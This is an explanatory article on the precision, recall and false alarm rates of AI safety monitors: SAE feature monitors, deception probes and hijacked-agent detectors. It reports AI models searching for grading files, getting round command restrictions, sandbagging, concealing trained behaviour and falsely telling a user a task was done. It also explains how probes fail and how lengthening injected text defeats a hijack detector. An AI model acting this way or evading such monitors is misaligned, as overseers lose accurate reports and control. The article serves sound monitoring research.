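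Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can leave a probe's ranking of prompts intact and still increase false alarms. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes from four base models to reasoning models distilled from them. AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011. On a separate set of benign prompts that sound harmful, the probes flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos used each probe's default threshold rather than one set for a target false alarm rate, so the rates on the base models were already far too high for most uses.

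Compression can instead make a fixed threshold flag fewer prompts, as in a study cited by Shire and Kim that removed half of a model's weights in a regular pattern. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated a more severe failure by adding small disturbances to a safety classifier's inputs. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance, while the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts would restore the false alarm rate, but the monitor would flag harmful prompts no more often than benign ones. An operator also needs labelled harmful prompts to detect this failure.

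## Dictionary features as monitors: which to watch and how precise they are

An SAE's dictionary contains tens of thousands of features, so an operator has to choose which ones to watch before setting any thresholds. Finding features that track a harm is a separate problem from measuring how often they activate on harmless text.

### Choosing features with knockoffs

The simplest way to choose features is to run labelled texts through the model and keep the features whose average activation differs most between harmful and harmless texts. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will differ by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that Barber and Candès introduced in 2015. Like Benjamini-Hochberg, knockoffs limit the false discovery rate, but a discovery here is a selected feature rather than an alarm.

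The method pairs each feature with an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has the same average and the same correlations with the other features. The researcher generates the knockoffs without using the labels, so they add no information about the labels beyond what the real features provide. Shuffling a feature's values between texts would be simpler, but it would make the comparison unfair by removing the feature's correlations with other features. For example, if a feature for exclamation marks often activates alongside a feature for praise, a classifier might give the exclamation marks some weight because of that overlap, which a knockoff keeps and a shuffled copy would lose.

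A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the originals and copies together. Each feature receives the statistic

*W* = |weight on the original| − |weight on its copy|

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its copy, and *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative statistics is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. For a target false discovery rate *q*, the threshold is the smallest *t* at which

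(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

For example, suppose nine features have statistics of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, −4, 3, 2 and −1, and the target is 20%. At *t* = 5, five features pass and none is at or below −5, so the estimate is (0 + 1)/5, or 20%. At *t* = 3, six features pass but one is below −3, so the estimate rises to (1 + 1)/6, or about 33%. No lower threshold meets the target either, so the method selects the top five.

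Because of the 1 in the numerator, a 10% target requires at least ten selected features. If only three features in a dictionary track a rare harm, the method will usually select none of them.

Enkhbayar applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features, and he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. With a 10% target, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features.

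### Why the other 383 features are not noise

Enkhbayar probably underestimates how many of the 512 features carry information about sentiment. He puts the share at about 25% and concludes that the rest are noise or spurious correlations, but only 180 features had statistics that were zero or negative. If unrelated features are equally likely to fall on either side of zero, at most about 360 are unrelated, which leaves at least about 150 related ones. Some of the 129 features his method selected are probably false positives, so it must have rejected a few dozen real ones.

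A rejected feature can still be a good detector, because the method tests whether a feature adds information that the other features lack. If two features both track praise and nearly always activate together, neither adds much to the other, and the method may reject both, even though either would be useful as a monitor.

The paper also calls features with strongly negative statistics misleading. But the method implies that about half of all unrelated features should have negative statistics, and that some of these will be strongly negative by chance.

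A more serious problem is that Enkhbayar generated the copies with a Gaussian model, which gives every copy a bell-curve distribution. SAE features are never negative and are often zero, whereas a Gaussian copy takes negative values and is almost never zero. The feature ranked third was active in only 5.2% of sentences, but its copy would have been nonzero in all of them. A classifier might favour one over the other for reasons unrelated to sentiment, and the coin-flip argument would then fail. Enkhbayar mentions the Gaussian assumption in the abstract but says in the introduction that the guarantee holds for any distribution.

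Shuffling the labels would test this, much as Eklund's team tested brain-imaging software with invented tasks. Any feature selected after shuffling would be a false positive, so a valid method with a 10% target should select nothing in at least 90% of shuffles. Enkhbayar reports no such test and uses only one random set of copies, though another set could lead to a different selection.

Enkhbayar's reported accuracy of 77.4% is weak evidence that the features work, because he measured it on the sentences used for training. He attributes it in one place to a classifier that used only the 129 selected features, and in another to one that used all 512 features and their copies. This matters because an ordinary linear classifier with 1,024 inputs would fit about 72% of 4,096 training sentences correctly even if the labels were assigned by coin flip, while one with 129 inputs would fit about 57%.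 The penalty Enkhbayar put on large weights would reduce both figures, but only a test on new sentences can show how well the features predict sentiment.

The first step of the procedure may be the most damaging for a safety monitor. It keeps only the 512 most active features and discards more than 98% of the dictionary, which is likely to include a feature for a rare harm. The remaining features also tend to be poor alarms on their own. The top-ranked feature was active in 74% of sentences, so its activation provides little information about any one sentence.

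Selecting only features that track the harm does not guarantee that most of their alarms will be true. If each selected feature performed only as well as the single monitor in the running example, the false discovery rate among features would be zero, but more than 99% of each feature's alarms would still be false.

### Labels describe the strongest activations

Many operators would choose features by their labels. Researchers usually produce a label by showing a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for instance, generates each label from the ten sentences with the highest activations and tests it against ten random sentences that don't activate the feature. Neither set includes sentences that activate the feature weakly, and random sentences are much easier to rule out than sentences that resemble the top ten but don't activate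 the feature.

This procedure tends to produce labels that are too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label will just mention "Tom", and a test on the same data will give it a perfect score. The researchers informally checked some of the paper's features by turning their labels into text-search patterns. About half the patterns matched the feature's behaviour almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

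Feature labels can be badly wrong. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of dictionary features, describes one feature as responding to web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) generated texts to fit that description, but none activated the feature, which responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature had a label about third-person verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. An operator who relied on such labels would miss most of what they expected the monitor to catch. A clear label also doesn't prove that the model has learned the concept, since SAEs trained on random networks produce features with plausible labels too.

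Weak activations cause the opposite error. *SAGE* (2025) tests proposed labels by writing new sentences and measuring how strongly the feature responds. One feature responded strongly to "terrestrial" in lists of habitats and weakly to "aquatic" when the two words appeared together. Another responded to the name of a particular Java error and weakly to the general word "Exception". Similarly, a feature for nerve agents might activate weakly on a paragraph about pesticides.

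### A benchmark where the true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts inside a real language model, so researchers can't directly check how well a dictionary recovers them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Some of these features tend to occur together, and others can appear only when a broader one is present, just as a golden retriever must be a dog. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several kinds of SAE on this data and tested each dictionary feature as a detector of the true feature it most resembled.

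They summarised the results with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary probes trained on the same activations with correct labels reached 0.974, with 98% precision and 97% recall. The labels gave the probes an advantage, and the comparison is not exact because the probes covered only the 4,096 most common features. The SAEs also had only 4,096 dictionary features to represent four times as many true features, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that dictionaries for real models are too small as well.

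A dictionary feature with an F1 of 0.88 would be far less precise at detecting a rare harm. Suppose a concept occurs in 0.4% of inputs, and the feature detects it with precision and recall of 88% each. Its false alarm rate is then about 0.05%. If the concept occurred in only 1 input in 100,000, and recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the feature's precision would fall to about 2%. The probe's precision would fall from 98% to about 11%.

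The benchmark also helps explain why weak activations are unreliable. The 16,384 features share only 768 dimensions, so their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. A feature's overlap with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, where 1 means the same direction. A feature present at a strength of 5 therefore adds about 0.75 to its neighbour's reading, so a reading of 0.75 could mean that the neighbour is faintly present or absent. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of the features vary more, F1 fell for every kind of SAE, because more true activations were weak enough to be confused with this noise.

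Allowing the SAE to have more features active at once raised recall and lowered precision. A developer sets this limit when training the SAE, so part of the trade-off is fixed before an operator chooses a threshold.

### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold removes weak activations, whether they are noise or faint signs of real harm. Suppose a feature in the running example responds strongly to explicit requests for a weapon, moderately to disguised ones, and weakly to much of chemistry. A day's results might look like this:

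| Threshold | Harmful conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation | 90 | 200,000 | 90% | 0.04% |
| Moderate | 60 | 5,000 | 60% | 1.2% |
| Strong | 20 | 20 | 20% | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is a serious problem for a monitor. The label is most accurate for texts that score above the highest threshold, and disguised requests are the least likely to score that high.

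*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The feature didn't activate at all on the French phrase, so lowering the threshold couldn't recover it. An operator who tested a similar weapons feature only in English would greatly overestimate its recall on multilingual traffic.

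Watching several narrow features together can restore recall but may lower precision. Suppose two features each raise 100 alarms, of which 80 are correct. If both catch the same 80 cases but their false alarms don't overlap, together they raise 120 alarms and precision falls from 80% to 67%. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes this effect in groups of features from game-playing agents.

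### Dictionary features and ordinary probes

A classifier that learns a weight for each feature can do better than a threshold on a single feature. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024) reports preliminary results from Anthropic for this approach on prompts about biological weapons. The classifiers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). They performed about as well as ordinary probes, and slightly better on some artificial test sets. Their clearest advantage was on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, where AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary probe.

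The features also made it easier to find a flaw in the training data. The feature classifier treated instructions for formatting an academic paper as a sign of harmlessness, because such instructions appeared mostly in the harmless examples. The researchers added similar instructions, such as a request for a 150-word abstract, to 300 harmful prompts. Both the feature classifier and the ordinary probe then classified almost all of these prompts as harmless.

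Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches much more broadly, on 113 datasets. They asked whether a developer who already had several standard methods would benefit from adding probes on SAE features. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. Adding SAE probes gave no consistent benefit, even with few training examples or unbalanced classes. Their most unbalanced datasets had 5% of cases in the smaller class, so the results don't show what happens when harm is very rare.

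The result depended on the strength of the competing probe:

| SAE probe | Competing probe | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled over all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last-token and attention probes | 8.7% |

Much of the apparent benefit of dictionary features came from reading the whole text, which an attention probe can also do. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that SAE features beat ordinary probes at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks, but those probes used only the last token. The paper's preferred method sums each feature's activations over the text and counts the feature as present if the total exceeds 1. An activation of 0.01 on every token would pass that threshold after about 100 tokens,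 so an operator would have to check the method's false alarm rate separately on long inputs.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, got better results with dictionary features from a version of GPT-4o. Their dictionary had about 512,000 features, and they usually kept the 1,000 that differed most between the two classes. Given enough training data, max-pooled SAE probes detected harassment, violence and false answers better than ordinary probes did. For harassment, as few as ten features could give competitive results.

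However, when Tillman and Mossing trained the probes on English and tested them on other languages, the SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary ones. This conflicts with what Bricken and colleagues found on translated prompts. Bricken's team had trained their dictionary largely on biology text, which may have helped, but the studies differ in too many other ways to identify the cause.

Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes mainly for cases where running the model a second time would take too much compute. Otherwise, they prefer to ask the model about the text and train a probe on the resulting activations. They also mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on more data, did at least as well as their best methods on harassment and violence.

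None of these comparisons measures false alarm rates as low as a large service needs. Tillman and Mossing's harassment test had 373 negative examples, so one false alarm would give a rate of 0.27%.

### Rakuten's filter for personal information

The Japanese technology company Rakuten uses dictionary features to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so it can remove them before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the system as the first known business use of SAEs to safeguard a language model. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and built the filter with Rakuten, so it had an interest in a good result.

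The filter passes each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs beside the one that answers the user. An SAE converts each token's activations into 32,768 features, and a classifier decides whether the token belongs to a piece of personal information. Goodfire trained the classifier only on artificial messages to protect privacy, then tested it on real ones in English and Japanese.

SAE probes lost less recall than ordinary probes when moved from artificial to real messages. This is encouraging for safety monitors, which also often learn from artificial examples. But a small language model fine-tuned for the task found as many exact matches as the SAE probes, and outperformed them when Goodfire also counted partial matches, such as most of an address. In English alone, the SAE probes didn't outperform ordinary ones. Goodfire suggests that its smaller dictionary and the Japanese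 text may explain why its results for SAE probes were better than those of Kantamneni and colleagues.

The SAE probe achieved an F1 of 96%, while the same Llama model achieved 51% when Goodfire simply prompted it to find the information. This shows that the activations contained information the model didn't reliably report, but not that an SAE was needed to extract it.

An F1 of 96% means precision and recall are both at least 92%. Goodfire gives no false alarm rate. Personal information is much more common than the harms in the running example, so a filter for those harms with the same error rates would have much lower precision.

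A false alarm from Rakuten's filter removes a harmless word or number, while a miss exposes someone's private details, so Goodfire prioritized recall.

### Watching features while training Claude

Anthropic has used dictionary features to look for misbehaviour by a model during training. According to the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested. An automated system found them by comparing pairs of texts with and without each concept, and researchers added others they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

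The system recorded each feature's highest activation in each training transcript and flagged whole transcripts in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as when Claude was only reading about deception or writing a dishonest character in a story. People reviewed the most concerning groups that remained.

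This cascade found real problems. In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation activated while the model searched a computer for files revealing how its work would be graded. In another, features for stealth and for bypassing security activated as the model found a way around restrictions on running commands.

The 1% threshold suits this use because a false alarm uses only some computing time and perhaps a reviewer's attention. A single feature with this threshold would flag about 100,000 conversations a day on the running example's traffic.

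Anthropic's account of this monitoring gives no false alarm rate, precision or recall for the features. The missing recall matters because Anthropic sometimes drew conclusions from a feature being inactive. In one case, the model's database search returned an answer it had been told not to look at. No concerning feature was active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the exposure was accidental. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the features activate during deliberate cheating.

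The same system card does report a control test for another tool, which converts activations into short text descriptions. Anthropic used it to look for signs that the model believed it was being tested, and found them in seven of about 2,700 turns (0.26%) of ordinary coding work by its own staff. In test scenarios, 7.6% of turns showed some form of awareness of being tested. If all seven findings in ordinary work were mistakes and the same error rate applied in the tests, about 3% of the positive turns in the tests would be false alarms. Anthropic cautions that the error rate could be higher in high-stakes situations, which were common in the tests but not in the coding work.

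A similar control for dictionary features would require running them on ordinary transcripts and having people read a sample of those flagged. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 doesn't include one. For that model, Anthropic used a different tool, which describes activations in words, on transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Using flagged transcripts makes real problems easier to find, but it can't show how often the tool would raise a false alarm on ordinary work.

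## Deception probes and hijack detectors at realistic base rates

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, introduced one of the best-known deception probes. They trained it on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on more elaborate deception than it had seen in training, such as a simulated trading agent that hides insider trading and a model that deliberately does badly on safety tests. They reported very high recall at a false alarm rate of 1%. Later studies found lower recall and showed that the probe also responds to role-play and to the wording of the prompt.

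*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method. The researchers present simple facts as the model's replies, using each fact twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They leave out the last five tokens, so a reply might be cut to "The blue whale is the". Because the reply is the same in both versions, the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the activations. In use, the probe scores every token of a reply, and the monitor averages the scores.

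The intended threshold allows alarms on 1% of replies to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. Goldowsky-Dill's team reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The monitor judges each reply by its average token score, but the code pooled the tokens from all the Alpaca replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded. When they set the threshold using reply averages, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

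Recall fell because the corrected threshold was higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. Pooling can have this effect because long replies supply most of the tokens. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies have ten tokens each and score highly, while the rest have 200. The short replies supply only 0.1% of the tokens, so they barely affect the threshold, but all 20 could raise alarms, flagging 2% of replies.

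Even with the corrected threshold, a 1% false alarm rate is too high when deception is rare. If 1 reply in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 7% of the alarms would be correct.

### Honest replies that raise alarms

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes on replies that deceive nobody: this one and another that its developers trained on role-play. In one test, the model played a game in which every answer had to be wrong. In another, it recited an actor's line, such as a student's made-up excuse. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the replies in these tests, and did the same with sarcasm. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line. When the model played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the first probe flagged 4% of replies and the role-play probe flagged 96%.

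The effect on a real service depends on how common such replies are. If they made up 2% of benign traffic and the probe flagged 90% of them, the overall false alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 2.8%. Nearly two-thirds of the false alarms would come from that 2%. The false alarm rate could be far higher on a service for fiction or role-play.

### Shortcuts in the prompt

A probe trained on contrasting instructions may learn to recognise the instruction rather than the deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.862 when distinguishing the ordinary assistant's true answers from a persona's false ones, but the opening instructions alone were enough to tell these answers apart. When both kinds of answer followed the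 same persona instructions, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than chance.

The probe also seems to rate disobedient answers as dishonest. In another test, the instructions asked for the answer to a sum to be given in square brackets, and the researchers compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.170, so it usually rated the wrong but obedient answer as more honest. The team's own probe, whose training included instructions to answer falsely, reached 0.976 on the shared-persona test, though it may rely on other, untested shortcuts. A model that answers in character isn't clearly lying, so these results are better evidence of what the probe responds to than of how much real deception it would miss.

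A probe's performance also depends on the wording of its training instructions. Natarajan's team trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. On one set of lies told under pressure, the AUROC was 0.374 with the original wording. Wording about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697, but the team chose that wording after seeing the test results, which probably exaggerates the gain.

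Tests made up mostly of instructed lies can hide these failures. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a lie detector on Llama-3.3-70B. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies were lies the model told without being instructed to, and the detector barely distinguished those from truthful replies. A detector that was perfect on the instructed lies and guessed at random on the others would also score 0.98.

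Recall at a fixed threshold can vary just as widely. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a probe that caught 99% of lies about matters such as whether the model was a human or an AI, but only 10% of the model's false denials that it knew the user's gender. The probe caught almost none of the model's false claims not to know how to do something dangerous. It caught 76% of deliberately wrong answers to dangerous questions, but its AUROC on that test was 0.31. Honest answers therefore usually scored higher than deliberately wrong ones, so most honest answers probably raised alarms too.

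Cooney's team also trained 13 models to conceal a behaviour or belief. On these models, their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest replies that raise no alarm) of 52%, down from 85% on prompted lies. If the false alarm rate was still 1%, recall was only about 5%. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was where the threshold was set.

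### What hijack detectors read

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors on records of finished agent runs. None of the detectors uses activations. The researchers trained most of them on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic runs, and set their thresholds to catch 80% of the attacked training runs. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set. The table gives results for AgentDrift, with AlignmentCheck's own alarm rule applied to that monitor.

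| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision if 2% of runs are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Length of the run, variety of tools, length of tool outputs and similar measures | 0.830 | 80% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined | The same measures and how often the agent called each tool | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence | The same measures and the order of the tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
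| Word-based | All the text in each step, including the attacker's | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% (at least 77%) |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | The user's request and the agent's tool calls, without their outputs | 0.856 | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same | 0.817 | 87% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

At a 2% attack rate, the combined detector raises about 12 false alarms for each true one. At 0.1%, it raises about 250 false alarms for each true one, a precision of 0.4%. About one run in five would have to be hijacked for half of its alarms to be correct.

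The word-based detector's success is misleading, because it learned quirks of how AgentDrift's creators generated the data. For example, the text "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training runs but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. On runs from AgentDojo, no detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either collection, reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the AgentDojo runs. With Llama, its precision at a 2% attack rate was still only 9.6%.

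Attackers can also manipulate the features a detector uses. The combined detector treats short tool outputs as suspicious, and an attacker who plants text in an output can make it longer. When Abbasi's team added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the longer attacks would still fool an agent.

### Hard negatives and failed attacks

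The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of hard negatives, so its precision depends on the mix of the two. At a 2% attack rate, precision is 11.7% if all benign runs are ordinary, 7.6% if 27% are hard negatives, as in the test, and 3.9% if all are hard negatives.

The detector also flagged 21.8% of failed attacks, in which the agent carried on with its task despite an attempt to hijack it. The precision figures above leave out these attempts. If 2% of runs are hijacked and another 8% are failed attempts, precision is 7.5% when alarms on failed attempts count as false and 16% when they count as correct. An operator who wants to find and block attackers would reasonably count those alarms as correct, while one who investigates damage might not.

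### Estimating an unknown base rate

Operators rarely know how many runs or conversations are harmful, but they can try to work it out from the flag rate. All alarms come from either harmful or benign units, so

flag rate = recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving this for the base rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists use to correct disease surveys for errors in the test:

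base rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Suppose a monitor flags 1.02% of conversations and has a recall of 95%. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.98% | 0.04% |
| 1.00% | 0.02% |
| 1.02% | 0% |

At false alarm rates above 1.02%, the estimate becomes negative, and analysts normally report it as zero. An error in recall affects the estimate much less. With a false alarm rate of 1.00%, reducing recall from 95% to 73% raises the estimate only from 0.021% to 0.028%.

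Measuring the false alarm rate to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes nearly a million benign conversations. Even then, the estimated base rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.04%. The operator must also remove any harmful conversations from that sample. If the sample is unfiltered traffic, the measured false alarm rate will be 1.02%, and the operator will wrongly conclude that there are no harmful conversations.

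A change in the mix of benign traffic can also look like a change in harm. If the combined hijack detector flagged 20% of runs, the estimated attack rate would be about 1.4% if 27% of harmless runs were hard negatives, but 4.7% if only 20% were. The method is more useful when harm is common compared with false alarms. In the running example, a 1% relative error in the false alarm rate would shift the estimate by more than the base rate itself.

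### Reading a sample of the alarms

Reviewers can measure precision by reading a random sample of alarms, without knowing the base rate, recall or false alarm rate. If they read 1,000 alarms and confirm three, the estimated precision is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06% to 0.87%.

If the monitor flags 1.02% of 10 million conversations, it raises 102,000 alarms, of which about 306 are correct (interval about 60 to 890). This result can also correct the Rogan-Gladen estimate. A false alarm rate of 1.00% would have meant about 20 correct alarms per 1,000, so finding only three suggests that the actual false alarm rate is closer to 1.017%.

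The sample has to be random, because the highest-scoring alarms are probably correct more often than the rest. If a few users cause many of the alarms, the sample should include alarms from many different users, or the confidence interval will be too narrow.

Reviewers' mistakes matter when correct alarms are so rare. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1 in 500 false alarms, they will make about two such mistakes in 1,000 reviews, enough to explain most of the three confirmations. A second, independent review of every confirmed case would remove many of these errors with little extra work.

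### Sampling conversations that raised no alarm

The 306 correct alarms include only the harmful conversations that the monitor caught. Even if reviewers read 1,000 random conversations that raised no alarm and find nothing harmful, up to about 0.3% of such conversations could still be harmful. In 10 million conversations, that is nearly 30,000 missed cases, so the monitor's recall could be as low as 1%.

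Reviewers can learn more by concentrating on scores just below the threshold, where missed harm is likely to be more common, but they then have to weight each result by the number of conversations it represents. For example, if they read 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations just below the threshold and find two harmful ones, they can estimate that this group contains about 200. They should still sample the lowest scores, because a monitor may give some kinds of harm no score, as Moustafa's probe nearly did with false claims of ignorance. Mixing the sampled conversations with the alarms, without telling reviewers which is which, also helps show how often reviewers see harm where there is none.

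### Letting review capacity set the threshold

If a team can review 500 conversations a day, it can read the 500 with the highest scores. The threshold is then the 500th-highest score, and the team doesn't need to know the base rate to predict its workload.

In the running example, this means a flag rate of 0.005%. Only 100 conversations are harmful, so precision among the 500 flagged can't exceed 20%. In the bell-curve model with an AUROC of 0.99, the top 500 would contain about 27 harmful conversations, for a precision of 5.4%. The next 500 would contain only about six more, for a precision of about 1.2%. An operator can use the precision of these extra reviews to decide whether to hire more reviewers.

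A ranking always fills the review queue, even on days with no harmful conversations. When harm rises sharply, the number of reviews stays the same, so more harmful conversations go unread. The operator can watch for such a rise by also counting the conversations that exceed a fixed score.

Keeping the number of alarms fixed doesn't guarantee that the alarms are useful either. Abbasi's team tested detectors on agents with unfamiliar tools, resetting each threshold on 200 unlabelled runs to keep the alarm rate the same as before. At a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks, because it no longer reliably scored attacks above normal runs.

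### When reviewers cannot recognise deception

A reply can look the same whether the model is deceiving someone, playing a role or mistaken. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe Gemini 2.5 Pro playing a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House and falsely assuring the President that it is secure. The model added descriptions of its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. In another test, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and it kept claiming this so firmly that they thought the instruction had changed its belief.

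Reviewers can record such cases as undecided instead of guessing. If they confirm three of 1,000 alarms, reject 900 and can't decide on 97, precision is between 0.3% and 10%, before allowing for sampling error. Even 10% may be too low to justify closing accounts or shutting down agents automatically.

They can also look for something easier to verify than an intention to deceive. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked whether an agent's report to the user contradicted the record of what it had seen or done. In one run, the agent couldn't forward a return label, so it wrote a text file with the same name and told the user it had sent the printable label. The record proves the report was misleading, whatever the agent intended. Precision measured this way applies to misleading reports and could be quite different for deliberate deception.

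A model's behaviour in other tasks can be evidence of what it believes. One model that Cooney's team trained denied knowing the user's gender, but used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. Written reasoning can also reveal a plan to deceive, but Smith's team warns that counting every case without such a plan as honest would miss deception that the model doesn't write down.

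When deception is rare, the flag rate is still quite a precise estimate of the false alarm rate, as it is for Anthropic's refusals. Recall is much harder to measure because that requires examples of real deception, which researchers have the same difficulty labelling.
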